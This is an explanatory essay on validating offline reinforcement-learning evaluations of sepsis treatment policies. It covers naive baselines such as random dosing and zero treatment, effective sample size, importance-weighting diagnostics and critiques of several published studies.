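Even a true tie between policies wouldn't explain a large estimated win. With a reward of ±100, each death averted is worth at most 200 points. Zero treatment's lead of 22.75 points in Luo and colleagues' data therefore corresponds to at least 11 fewer deaths per hundred patients, when only about 15 per hundred died under the doctors. In the three trials, the most favourable limit for fluid restriction is 4.7 fewer deaths per hundred, and vasopressors and rescue fluids were available to those patients.

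Research on fluid restriction gives reason for caution about such margins. Shapiro and colleagues note that observational studies had suggested restriction might be better, but their own trial didn't confirm this. *Fluid-limiting treatment strategies among sepsis patients in the ICU*, a retrospective analysis, points out that the observational studies linking large fluid volumes to death didn't convincingly control for confounding by indication, in which doctors give more fluid to patients who are already more likely to die. The same bias raises the score of a zero-treatment policy.

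A naive policy may score as well as the doctors without anyone being able to settle whether it really is as good. If the estimator is wrong, the learned policy's score is doubtful too. If the estimator is right, a rule that ignores the patient matches intensive-care doctors, so beating the doctors doesn't show that the algorithm learned anything useful about individual patients. In either case, if the learned policy scores no higher than the naive one, there is no evidence that learning helped.

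A better solution is to choose baselines that are almost certainly harmful. McMullan and Silversides describe two trials in which aggressive treatment increased deaths. FEAST enrolled more than 3,000 children with severe febrile illness and poor circulation. About 10.5% of those given rapid fluid infusions died within 48 hours, compared with 7.3% of those who weren't. Andrews and colleagues tested a protocol of rapid fluids, vasopressors and blood transfusions in adults with septic shock. Mortality was 48.1% under the protocol and 33% under usual care.

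Both trials took place in Africa, and their results may not carry over to the hospitals that supply most sepsis records. A policy of giving everyone large fluid doses also has the same weakness as the maximum-treatment baseline, because confounding by severity will probably make it lose even under a badly biased estimator.

The most useful harmful baseline is one that would score well if the suspected fault were present. If the analyst worries that the records omit severity, the baseline should undertreat the sickest patients, for instance by withholding vasopressors from everyone whose blood pressure stays dangerously low after fluids. No trial has measured the death rate under this rule. CLOVERS delayed vasopressors in one group but didn't forbid them. Still, few doctors would defend the rule, and it is harder to defend than withholding both fluids and vasopressors from a mixed group in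 which many patients need neither.

### Why a loss proves little

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, random dosing scored far below the doctors, but its effective sample size (ESS) was 1.0 out of 500. With the same weights, random dosing would have won under weighted importance sampling (WIS) if the one heavily weighted patient had survived, and lost otherwise. Its loss therefore gives no reassurance about the evaluation.

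An estimator can also score naive policies correctly and still overrate the learned one, because only the learned policy is chosen for its high estimates. Suppose 25 doses are equally good and the estimate for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the 25 estimates is about 10 points too high on average. Random dosing averages over all 25, so its score is typically off by only about one point. The learned policy picks the dose with the highest estimate, so it appears to beat random dosing by about 10 points even though the two are equally good.

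A policy's score is biased upward when researchers calculate it with the same value estimates that the learning algorithm used to choose the policy's actions. In the Korean stroke data, Rhee compared such scores with those from fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which trains a separate model for the finished policy. Over about 450 training runs, the algorithm's own estimates of the gain over the doctors were between 5 and 131 times as large as FQE's. FQE reduces the bias but doesn't remove it if both models learn from the same records of patients who did well by chance. If a naive policy scores below the doctors, that is no evidence that the learned policy's score is free of this bias.

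### The odds after a win and after a loss

Bayes' rule shows how unequal the two results are. It multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose that a sound estimator lets a particular naive policy beat the doctors 5% of the time, and that an estimator whose weights have collapsed onto a few patients does so 50% of the time. These numbers are invented for illustration. Then

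$$\frac{P(\text{win}\mid\text{collapsed})}{P(\text{win}\mid\text{sound})}=\frac{0.50}{0.05}=10,\qquad \frac{P(\text{loss}\mid\text{collapsed})}{P(\text{loss}\mid\text{sound})}=\frac{0.50}{0.95}\approx0.53.$$

A win multiplies the odds of collapse by ten, and a loss only about halves them.

| Probability of collapse before the check | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 12% |
| 50% | 91% | 34% |
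| 80% | 98% | 68% |

An analyst who starts with even odds and sees the naive policy lose should still put the probability of collapse at about one in three. Canceling a single win would take three or four independent losses, but losses on the same records are rarely independent. If one patient has nearly all the weight under both random dosing and zero treatment, that patient's death makes both policies lose, and the second loss adds no information.

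A win is considerably weaker evidence of collapse if the naive policy might not be worse than the doctors. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it is as good as they are, in which case it would win half the time under a sound estimator. The probability of a win under a sound estimator then rises from 5% to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14%, and a win multiplies the odds of collapse by only 3.6. If the baseline is so harmful that it would win just 1% of the time under a sound estimator, a win multiplies those odds by 50.

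The 50% also depends on the kind of collapse. If a single patient has all the weight and 85% of patients survive, a useless policy wins about 85% of the time under a survival reward. A win then multiplies the odds of collapse by 17, and a loss divides them by about six. A loss would therefore be fairly good evidence against collapse, but the ESS measures collapse directly.

If a bias affects only the learned policy, the naive policy wins 5% of the time with or without the bias. The likelihood ratios for a win and a loss are then both one, so neither result changes the odds that the bias is present.

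### Many baselines and many metrics

When an analyst makes many comparisons, a naive policy can win some by chance, so Luo and colleagues are too strict when they write that naive baselines should intuitively not win even once. Their WIS results include 60 comparisons of a naive policy with the doctors. If the naive policy had a 5% chance of winning each comparison under a sound estimator, we would expect three wins, and the chance of at least one would be 95% if the comparisons were independent.

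The naive policies won 35 of the 60 comparisons, far more than the three expected from a sound estimator. But the comparisons share patients and weights, so they aren't independent. In the extreme case where all 60 depended on the same record, a sound estimator would have a 5% chance of producing 60 wins. Repeating the comparisons on different patients would be more informative than trying another version of WIS.

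They also counted how often each policy had the best score of all ten. On the whole test set there were 12 contests under WIS, four for each reward, and naive policies won five. If the scores had nothing to do with the quality of the policies, the five naive policies would win half of the contests on average, or six. The result is therefore close to what a random ranking would give, although 12 related contests are too few to establish that the ranking was random.

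Trying many methods can hide faults as well as raise false alarms. Suppose an analyst tries four collapsed estimators and reports one under which random dosing loses. If random dosing wins half the time under each estimator, independently of the others, the analyst has a 94% chance of finding at least one under which it loses. Choosing the estimator, the reward and the baselines before seeing any scores prevents this.

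The same applies to the learned policy's result. Rhee designed 14 rewards and considered the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the usual significance threshold by the number of tests. With 14 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0036. The gain of 0.0069 (p = 0.048) would no longer be significant, but the gain of 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) would. However, the correction accounts for chance, not bias, and the larger gain mostly disappeared once Rhee adjusted the reward for patients' condition at the start.

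### Intervals for the difference

The second premise says that the naive policy scored higher, and the analyst needs to know whether the lead could be due to the particular patients in the test set. Separate intervals for the two scores don't answer this, because both scores come from the same patients. If the test set happens to contain unusually healthy people, both scores may rise together. The variance of the difference is

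$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_n-\bar G)=\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_n)+\operatorname{Var}(\bar G)-2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat V_n,\bar G).$$

Suppose the standard errors are 2.5 points for the naive policy and 1.5 for the doctors, and the correlation between the two scores is 0.8. The standard error of the difference is then about 1.6. A 4-point lead has a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 7.1 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The separate intervals for the two scores, about ±4.9 and ±2.9 points, would overlap, so an analyst who relied on them might wrongly dismiss the win.

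A paired bootstrap directly estimates the difference between two policies' scores by computing both scores on each bootstrap sample and subtracting. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports this difference between a learned policy and clinicians, using WIS scores across 10,000 bootstrap samples. An analyst can use the same method to compare each naive policy with the clinicians, and the learned policy with each naive policy.

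If the interval for the naive policy's lead includes zero, the check is inconclusive and the analyst shouldn't record it as passed. Random dosing may have scored below the doctors, but the data are also compatible with a score above theirs. Pairing helps little when one patient determines the naive policy's score, because that score is then almost uncorrelated with the average over all patients. The bootstrap interval can also be misleading in that case, because if the records contain no patients treated as a harmful policy would treat them, resampling can't add the deaths that policy would have caused.

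## Running the check alongside other diagnostics

An analyst who chooses the baselines after seeing the scores can usually find some that lose to the doctors. To avoid this, the analyst can make the choices while the outcomes are still hidden:

1. Write down the reward, the estimator, the baselines and the smallest gain over the doctors that would matter. For sepsis, the baselines could be random dosing, zero treatment, the action-frequency policy, a separately trained clone, and a rule that withholds vasopressors from patients whose blood pressure stays dangerously low.
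2. Write down which results will stop the analysis. Examples are a learned policy whose effective sample size (ESS) is below a stated minimum, a clone whose score differs from the recorded return by more than the smallest gain that matters, and a harmful baseline whose lead over the doctors has an interval entirely above zero.
3. Split the patients into training and test sets, fit the behaviour model, and fix the softening and truncation. Use the same ones for every policy.
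4. Calculate every policy's weights on the test patients without looking at the outcomes. Report the ESS, the largest weight as a share of the total, and the average weight before any normalising or truncating.
5. Add the outcomes. Report each policy's score and interval, with a paired interval for its difference from the recorded return.
6. If none of the stopping results has occurred, compare the learned policy with the doctors and with the best-scoring naive policy.

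Step 4 works because the ESS depends only on the weights, as *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) points out. The analyst can therefore abandon a hopeless evaluation before seeing an attractive score and being tempted to keep it. The share of step ratios that reach a truncation limit cannot replace the ESS. In the sepsis study by Pei and colleagues, 47% of the ratios reached the limit under their own policy and 0.84% under random dosing, yet both policies had an ESS below 2.

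If a harmful baseline loses but has a low effective sample size, the analyst should record the check as inconclusive and rely more on the other tests.

### The average weight

With correct behaviour probabilities and full overlap, the weights of any target policy average about 1 over many records. London and Joachims (2022), in *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback*, used this to test recommendation logs in which each record is a single decision, stored with the probability of the system's choice. They used two of the naive policies as targets. For the random policy, the expected average weight is the share of actions that the logging system can choose, so it is 0.8 if the system can never choose 5 of 25 actions. The policy that always picks the same item can reveal incorrect probabilities. Its average weight falls below 1 if a later filter blocks that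 item on some pages but the log keeps the original probabilities.

In simulations with ten actions and 100,000 records, both versions almost always detected an action that was missing from at least a tenth of the records. The one-item version raises more false alarms as the number of actions grows, because the whole check fails if any single item fails. With 25 independent tests at 99% confidence, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22%.

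London and Joachims warn against running the test on trained policies. A policy that has overfitted the log can have an average far from one even when the log is sound. A policy that copies the logging system has an average of one whatever is wrong with the log.

For hospital stays, averaging the importance ratios of single steps works better than averaging those of whole trajectories. With random dosing, the dose frequencies that Luo and colleagues printed, and 2,100 patients with 13 steps each, the average trajectory weight has a theoretical standard error of about 1,500, which is too large for a useful comparison with its expected value of one. The average ratio over all 27,300 steps has a standard error of about 0.013.

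This version can expose a poor behaviour model that naive scores miss. In an earlier made-up example, doctors gave a rare dose to 10% of patients, but the model estimated the probability at 2% for the mildly ill half. A policy of always giving the rare dose has an average ratio of 5 among the mildly ill and 1 among the severely ill, or 3 overall. If the same error affects the severely ill instead, the average is still 3, even though random dosing then scores below the doctors and so appears to pass.

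The test can't detect an unrecorded cause of both action and outcome. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) proves that if analysts estimate the behaviour probabilities by counting actions in the log, the expected average weight is one for every target policy, with or without such a cause.

One example has a niche item, which one group of users always likes and the other never likes, and a general item that 70% of both groups like. The groups are equally large, and the system, which knows each user's group, picks the better item 90% of the time. An analyst who doesn't know which group each user is in estimates that 90% of users would like the niche item if everyone received it, when the true figure is 50%. The average weight is still exactly one, so the estimate passes the test despite the error.

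A naive baseline does better here. The niche item's recorded success rate is 80%, so showing it to everyone appears to beat a system that tailors its choices. An analyst who finds that implausible has reason to suspect a hidden cause.

### Who the weighted patients are

Gottesman and colleagues found that the few patients who matched their learned policy had unusually short stays. That is a warning sign, but a good policy might really shorten stays. Measurements taken before the first decision are better for this comparison, because no policy can change them. If $X$ is such a measurement, for example age or organ failure on admission, then with correct weights

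$$\frac{\sum_i w_iX_i}{\sum_i w_i}\approx\frac1n\sum_iX_i,$$

up to sampling error.

Suppose 30% of patients are severely ill on arrival and doctors treat all of them. Weighting the data for the zero-treatment policy then reduces the share of severely ill patients from 30% to 0%. The analyst can make the same comparison using the learned policy's weights to find faults that the naive policies don't have.

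The comparison works only for recorded measurements. If the data don't include severity, the weighted patients may match the cohort on every recorded measurement, and zero treatment may still score highest.

### Possible values and agreement between estimators

Every score should lie within the range of possible returns. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) always passes this check, so a more useful test is to convert each score into deaths per hundred patients and ask whether any treatment could achieve that rate. A doubly robust (DR) score outside the range is a clear sign that the estimate has failed, as happened for random dosing in the study by Pei and colleagues.

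Comparing DR with fitted Q evaluation (FQE) tests whether the importance-weighted correction changes the answer much. In the Korean stroke data, Rhee allowed a difference of 0.02. The two estimates differed by 0.055 with the original reward and by 0.007 with the reward adjusted for patients' initial prognosis. But the allowed difference is about twice the gain of 0.0101 that first looked highly significant in that study, so two estimates could meet this standard even if one was above the doctors' value and the other below it. A sensible tolerance is a fraction of the gain the analyst hopes to detect.

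Agreement between two evaluation methods is weak evidence if both share a fault. *EHR-MPC*, which plans sepsis treatment with a model of how patients' conditions change, treats agreement between weighted importance sampling (WIS) and simulation as stronger evidence than either alone. That is reasonable for errors caused by a few large weights, since the simulation doesn't use weights. But both methods rely on the same hospital records, so an unrecorded factor that affects both treatment and death can bias their estimates in the same direction.

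### How large the effective sample size should be

Rhee says a commonly recommended threshold is an ESS of at least 10% of patients, and credits it to a 2007 paper by Kang and Schafer. That paper is about estimating an average from incomplete data, not about sequences of treatment decisions. Rhee's ESS was 1/48 of that threshold, so the exact threshold made no difference there, but it would matter in a less extreme case.

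A percentage also allows very different precision in different studies. If a share $p$ of patients survive, the standard error of an estimated survival rate is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{\text{ESS}}}.$$

With 85% survival, an effective sample size (ESS) equal to 10% of a 500-patient test set gives a standard error of 5 percentage points, and an ESS equal to 10% of Rhee's 44,894 patients would give 0.5 points. An analyst who needs a standard error of 1 point needs an ESS of about 1,275, regardless of the database's size.

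Some groups set an absolute minimum ESS. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) required an ESS of at least 200 when selecting sepsis policies, then repeated the selection with other cutoffs. Its proposed method generally still outperformed the alternatives. By the formula above, an ESS of 200 gives a standard error of 2.5 points, too large to detect most plausible improvements in sepsis care.

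*Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) used the same minimum and also tested removing it. Without the minimum, the highest sepsis score, 96.32, went to an algorithm with an ESS of 1.27 and an interval from 57 to 100. The paper's own method scored lower, at 87.63, but its ESS of 528 made that estimate more reliable.

*Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) tested different thresholds on artificial problems with known answers. Low thresholds excluded nothing. Higher ones removed bad policies, but beyond some point they also rejected good ones. Policies close to the logging policy seldom needed a threshold. The best percentage cutoff therefore depends on the problem.

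The ESS can also look respectable because the sample lacks the patients who matter most. In the earlier ten-patient example, the ESS under random dosing was only 1.67 because one patient received two rare actions. If that patient had instead received three usual actions, the ESS would have been 4.0. The sample would have looked better but contained less information about the effects of random dosing. However, the average weight would have fallen to 0.45, so reporting it next to the ESS can help reveal that such patients are missing.

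### After a failure

If the fitted behaviour model's own WIS score differs from the recorded return, the code contains an error, which the analyst should find before interpreting any other result. If a separate clone scores far from the recorded return, the estimator can't evaluate even a small departure from practice. If a harmful baseline beats the doctors with a high ESS, collapsed weights are an unlikely explanation. The analyst should look for missing causes, such as unrecorded decisions to stop treatment, and check the behaviour model.

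After any repair, the analyst should rerun all the baselines, preferably on different patients, because the repair may work only for those in the failed run. If no repair works, the analyst should report that the records can't show whether the policy is better.

When the effective sample size (ESS) is too low, the usual options are to collect better data by making the logging system choose rare actions more often, or to evaluate a less ambitious target policy that gives more probability to the recorded actions. The paper on the customer support bot describes both. A company can change how its own bot logs data, but an analyst with old hospital records can only change the target policy.

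*An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) did this for patients with low blood pressure. It reduced 102,844 recorded time points to 19 groups of similar situations in which doctors often made different choices. Its policies choose among four options in those groups (no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both) and follow usual practice everywhere else, so only the decisions in the 19 groups affect the weights.

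| Policy | WIS score | ESS |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −0.67 | 1,000 |
| Trained on blood pressure | −0.44 | 771 |
| Trained on predicted mortality | −0.48 | 785 |
| Trained on survival | −0.30 | 705 |

These scores don't depend on a handful of patients, but they can still be biased. In the two groups with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three learned policies recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may have seen no way to save some of these patients. If the doctors' reasons for treating some patients and not others were missing from the data, the ESS would be just as high.

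A naive policy that follows current practice outside the 19 groups and gives no treatment inside them could test this. Because it departs from current practice in so few groups, its ESS should be much higher than that of a policy that never treats anyone. If it scored higher than current practice, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance. The published comparison includes only the three learned policies and current practice.

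### The cost of staying close to practice

An analyst can also raise the ESS by mixing a policy with the behaviour model, as Pei and colleagues did at their second hospital. For a single decision, the cost of mixing is easy to calculate. Let the mixture follow the policy $q$ with probability $\lambda$ and the behaviour model otherwise. Each patient's weight becomes $1-\lambda+\lambda w_i$, so under plain importance sampling the mixture's lead over the recorded return is

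$$\frac1n\sum_i(1-\lambda+\lambda w_i)G_i-\bar G=\lambda\,(\hat V_q-\bar G).$$

The estimated lead and its standard error both shrink by the factor $\lambda$. If 500 patients have an ESS of 1 and their weights average one, mixing with $\lambda=0.1$ raises the ESS to about 83. But the ratio of the lead to its standard error doesn't change, so the larger ESS adds no evidence about $q$. The equation isn't exact for WIS or for many decisions, but a mixture that mostly follows the doctors will still get a score close to theirs.

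The result is useful if the hospital would use the mixture. Zhang and colleagues' policies are closer to something a hospital would use, because a doctor could follow usual care in most situations and consider a different treatment in a few. Steps 3 and 6 of the procedure conflict when the learned policy needs heavy mixing. The analyst must treat every policy alike, so the baseline has to be mixed just as heavily, and a heavily mixed baseline can hardly lose. Restricting the naive policy to the same situations as the learned one keeps the comparison fair without diluting the baseline.

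### What recent papers include

Naive policies still appear irregularly in treatment studies. Liu and colleagues (2024) scored random ventilator settings and the most common setting, and Matsson and colleagues (2025) scored random treatment for sepsis and arthritis. Sun and Tang normalised WIS separately for different lengths of stay and set a minimum ESS when choosing policies. *Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 19.6% lower estimated mortality from sepsis than under the best competing method, but this doesn't show how the same evaluation would score random dosing.

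*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) compares two learned policies by how often they agree with doctors and by the values that the learning algorithm assigns to their doses. The proposed policy agreed with the doctors at 64% of steps and the standard one at 69%. A policy that always gave the most common dose would show how much agreement is possible without learning. The paper includes a cloned policy in the robot experiments but not in the sepsis results. The algorithm also assigned slightly higher values to the proposed policy's doses than to the doctors', by 0.0138, but choosing doses for their high estimated values tends to favor doses whose values are overestimated.

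Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, include random dosing as a "sanity check". They avoid off-policy evaluation because they trained each policy on a different reward, so the estimated values would not be comparable. Instead, they test whether patients did worse when their doses were further from a policy's recommendations, after adjusting for measures of initial severity. For their own policy, larger differences were associated with higher mortality and fewer days free of organ support. For random dosing, the associations were weak or inconsistent.

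Random dosing is an easy baseline to beat in this analysis. With five levels of a drug, a random recommendation is on average 2 levels away from the dose of a patient who received the lowest level, 1.2 from the middle level, and 2 from the highest, so the distance hardly distinguishes low doses from high ones. Zero treatment would be a harder baseline to beat. As in the mortality plots that Gottesman and colleagues criticised, distance from zero treatment could be strongly associated with mortality unless the adjustment for severity were very good. Tan and colleagues also report that patients whose treatment differed more from the policy's recommendations received more drugs, but any policy that tends to recommend low doses would produce that result.

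*EHR-MPC* compares its planned treatments with those chosen by a learned Q-network and by the doctors. An obvious naive baseline is to give every patient large amounts of steroids, which might do very well in the paper's simulator. When the researchers entered a steroid dose 20 times instead of once over a simulated day, predicted mortality among patients with substantial organ failure fell from 38% to 12%. The mortality version of *EHR-MPC* also recommended more steroids than the doctors gave, so scoring this baseline would show how much the planning adds.

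*Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) also evaluates sepsis policies in a simulator and includes random dosing. The main comparisons in these 2026 studies, and in those of Rhee and of Pei and colleagues, are as follows.

| Study | Naive policies | How it scores policies |
|---|---|---|
| Wanjari | None for sepsis | Agreement with doctors, the algorithm's own values |
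| Tan and colleagues | Random | Regression of outcomes on distance from recommended doses |
| *EHR-MPC* | None | Per-decision WIS, fitted simulator |
| Chen and colleagues | Random | Fitted simulator |
| Rhee | Clone | FQE, with DR as a check |
| Pei and colleagues | Random, clone | DR, FQE |

Six papers are too few to show how common each choice is, but none of them scores a policy of never treating. That policy is the most likely to reveal that the data don't fully capture how sick patients were.

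### Random dosing in a fitted simulator

Chen and colleagues trained their policies on data from 5,000 patients. The policies chose among three levels each of fluids and vasopressors. They fitted a simulator to the records and ran every policy in it from the starting conditions of other patients. The reward was the negative of the next organ-failure score, so rewards closer to zero were better.

| Policy | Score |
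|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' policy | −5.33 |
| Clinicians | −5.59 |
| Three other learned policies | −5.88, −5.92 and −6.69 |
| Random | −8.27 |

Random dosing did far worse than the clinicians, as it should. This rules out a simulator in which doses make no difference, since every policy would then score about the same. The result also can't come from a few heavily weighted patients, because a simulator uses no importance weights.

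But confounding by severity could produce the same ranking. The random policy gives the top level of at least one drug at 56% of steps. If the simulator has learned that high doses lead to organ failure, only because sicker patients receive higher doses, random dosing will score badly as a result of that error. A zero-treatment policy would separate the two explanations better, because the same error would raise its score.

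Chen and colleagues conclude from the gap that all the algorithms learned useful treatment patterns. But three of the four scored below the clinicians, so an accurate copy of the clinicians would probably have beaten them without learning from outcomes. Chen and colleagues' own policy leads the clinicians by 0.26, about a tenth of the clinicians' lead over random dosing. A simulator accurate enough to detect the larger difference could still be wrong about the smaller one.

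A clone run in the same simulator would help measure that error. If it scored −5.3 instead of −5.59, the apparent improvement would disappear. If it scored close to −5.59, the simulator would at least reproduce the results of ordinary care, although it might still overrate a policy that exploits the simulator's errors.
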